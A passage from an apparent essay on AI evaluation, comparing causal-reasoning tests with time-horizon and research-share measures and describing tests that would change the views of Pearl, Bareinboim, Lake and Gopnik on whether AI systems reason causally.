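| Condition | Causal tests | Length of tasks | Share of research tasks |
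|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence requires it | Yes, though not at a perfect level | Yes | Yes, for research a person could do |
| Weaker systems lack it | Only if the tests cover many kinds of system | Mostly | Mostly |
| Separate from memory | Yes, with causal roles assigned at random | Only if the tasks are new | Largely, since the work is new |
| Predicts other gains | Unknown | Probably, for similar work | Probably, for AI research |

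The other two markers are better measures of overall progress because they are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but they are less useful for finding out why an agent fails. An agent may fail a ten-hour task because it misread a file, lost track of its plan or mistook a symptom for a cause, and all three lower its time horizon equally. A causal test can isolate the last of these errors. A long time horizon also does not guarantee that an agent will solve short causal problems, such as choosing which variable to set in a three-variable chain, which might take a person a minute.

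### What would change each side's mind

In The Peterman Post interview, Pearl proposes his own test, in which a system would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, run some experiments, and act as an automated scientist without articles from the internet. He thinks language models would fail.

Models have already been trained on the articles about smoking, so disconnecting one from the internet would not be enough. The test needs an unfamiliar system, or one with causal roles assigned at random, as in ACED-Repair. An agent would have to find the graph from data and a limited number of experiments, then predict the results of combinations nobody had tried. The best current agents succeed too rarely to pass, especially when a fault has two causes. If they began to succeed regularly, Pearl would have to accept the result to be consistent with his remark about faking intelligence, even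 if nobody could find a graph inside them.

Bareinboim would learn the most from a model that still did not know how common things are but reliably predicted the effects of new interventions. Lake and his colleagues would need to see a system learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person and then pursue a new goal without further practice. Gopnik's work suggests a test in which researchers leave an agent alone with a new machine, give it no goal, and see whether it learns how the machine works, as children do. Success would remove her main contrast between AI and children, but it would not persuade her that AGI exists.

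If tests of causal ability add nothing to other measures of progress, causal scores should rise in step with other scores. There would be evidence against this view if agents kept proving theorems and completing longer programming tasks but still could not repair systems with two faults. The evidence would be stronger if the same agents also made little progress in medicine or economic policy, where experiments are slow and important causes often go unrecorded.
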